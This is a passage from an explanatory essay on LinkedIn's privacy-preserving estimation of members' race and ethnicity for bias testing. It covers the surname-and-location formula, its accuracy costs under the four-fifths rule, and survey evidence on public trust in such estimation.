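LinkedIn chose to estimate. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, explain the method, which uses census tables to calculate how likely a member is to belong to each of six racial and ethnic categories. For a person with surname *s* living in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is

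$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_k P(k \mid s)\,P(g \mid k)}$$

To take an example with invented figures, suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B. Suppose also that 2% of group B live in a certain area, compared with 0.5% of group A. The probability that someone with that surname in that area belongs to group B is then (0.6 × 0.02)/(0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.005), or 86%. The test counts this person as 0.86 of a member of group B and 0.14 of a member of group A, so LinkedIn never assigns anyone to a single group.

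The formula assumes that within an ethnic group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is often false. For example, Badrinarayanan and colleagues mention that people with the surname Kim may be especially common in Los Angeles's Koreatown. The estimates also seem less accurate for younger people.

LinkedIn takes several steps to protect the estimates. One team calculates them and another holds the results of the AI system under test. Both teams encrypt members' identity numbers so that they can match records without revealing who anyone is, and they delete these numbers before the calculation. The first team then adds up the encrypted results, weighted by the estimates, and the second team decrypts only the totals. LinkedIn also randomly changes about 5% of the volunteered answers before combining them with the estimates, so that nobody can be sure what a particular person said.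 Members can opt out of the tests.

#### The cost in accuracy

Osoba and colleagues warn that vague estimates of group membership shrink the measured gap between groups, as the misclassified applicants did in the first section. Suppose the invented company's 700 applicants fall into two sets: 400 people with an 85% chance of belonging to group A and 300 with a 20% chance. Suppose also that these percentages are accurate and that the software selects 20% of group A and 15% of group B in both sets. The weighted calculation gives selection rates of about 18.8% and 16.7%. The impact ratio is therefore 0.89 instead of 0.75, so software that fails the four-fifths rule would appear to pass.

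The error depends on how the bias arises. In the postcode example, the software chose people only by where they lived, so accurate estimates based on the same postcodes would have recovered the true ratio of 0.75 exactly. Such estimates are therefore better at detecting bias that works through location than bias that works through, say, schools or career gaps.

Osoba and colleagues report that tests of two of LinkedIn's ranking systems found no statistically significant difference between groups. For one of the systems, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group to get enough data, which could hide a problem affecting only one of the three. The results are reassuring, but they would be more so if they came from accurate data on each group.

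Testing the encrypted system also cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable ordinary one, and the method is hard to use in Europe. It relies on the US census and its standard categories. The groups at most risk in Europe differ from country to country, and few countries have comparable tables. An EU company would also still need a legal exception, because the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data also covers guesses about such data.

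#### The cost in trust

People seem to prefer being asked for sensitive data to having it estimated, even though estimating spares them an intrusive question. In the CDEI study, 36% of people were comfortable with an organisation testing its fairness by predicting their traits from information it already held, while 65% were comfortable giving information about those traits to a third party. Compared with using a postcode, predicting traits from a photograph of someone's face made people 25.7 percentage points less likely to choose a scheme, and using social media made them 18.4 points less likely.

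Technology that prevented the organisation from identifying individuals made no clear difference to people's choices. LinkedIn's elaborate encryption may therefore protect its members well without earning much of their trust. Participants in the study by He and colleagues did value extra protection, but they were giving their own data and had seen how the protection worked.

People most often chose schemes in which the organisation told them privately about the prediction. They were 8.7 points less likely to choose a scheme in which it told nobody, and 5.3 points less likely to choose one in which it told them privately and also announced the practice on its website. CDEI doesn't explain why the announcement made a scheme less popular, and the announcement was about predicting traits, not about the results of a test. The result still gives some reason to doubt that visible testing builds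 trust, because people liked this kind of testing less when it was more visible.
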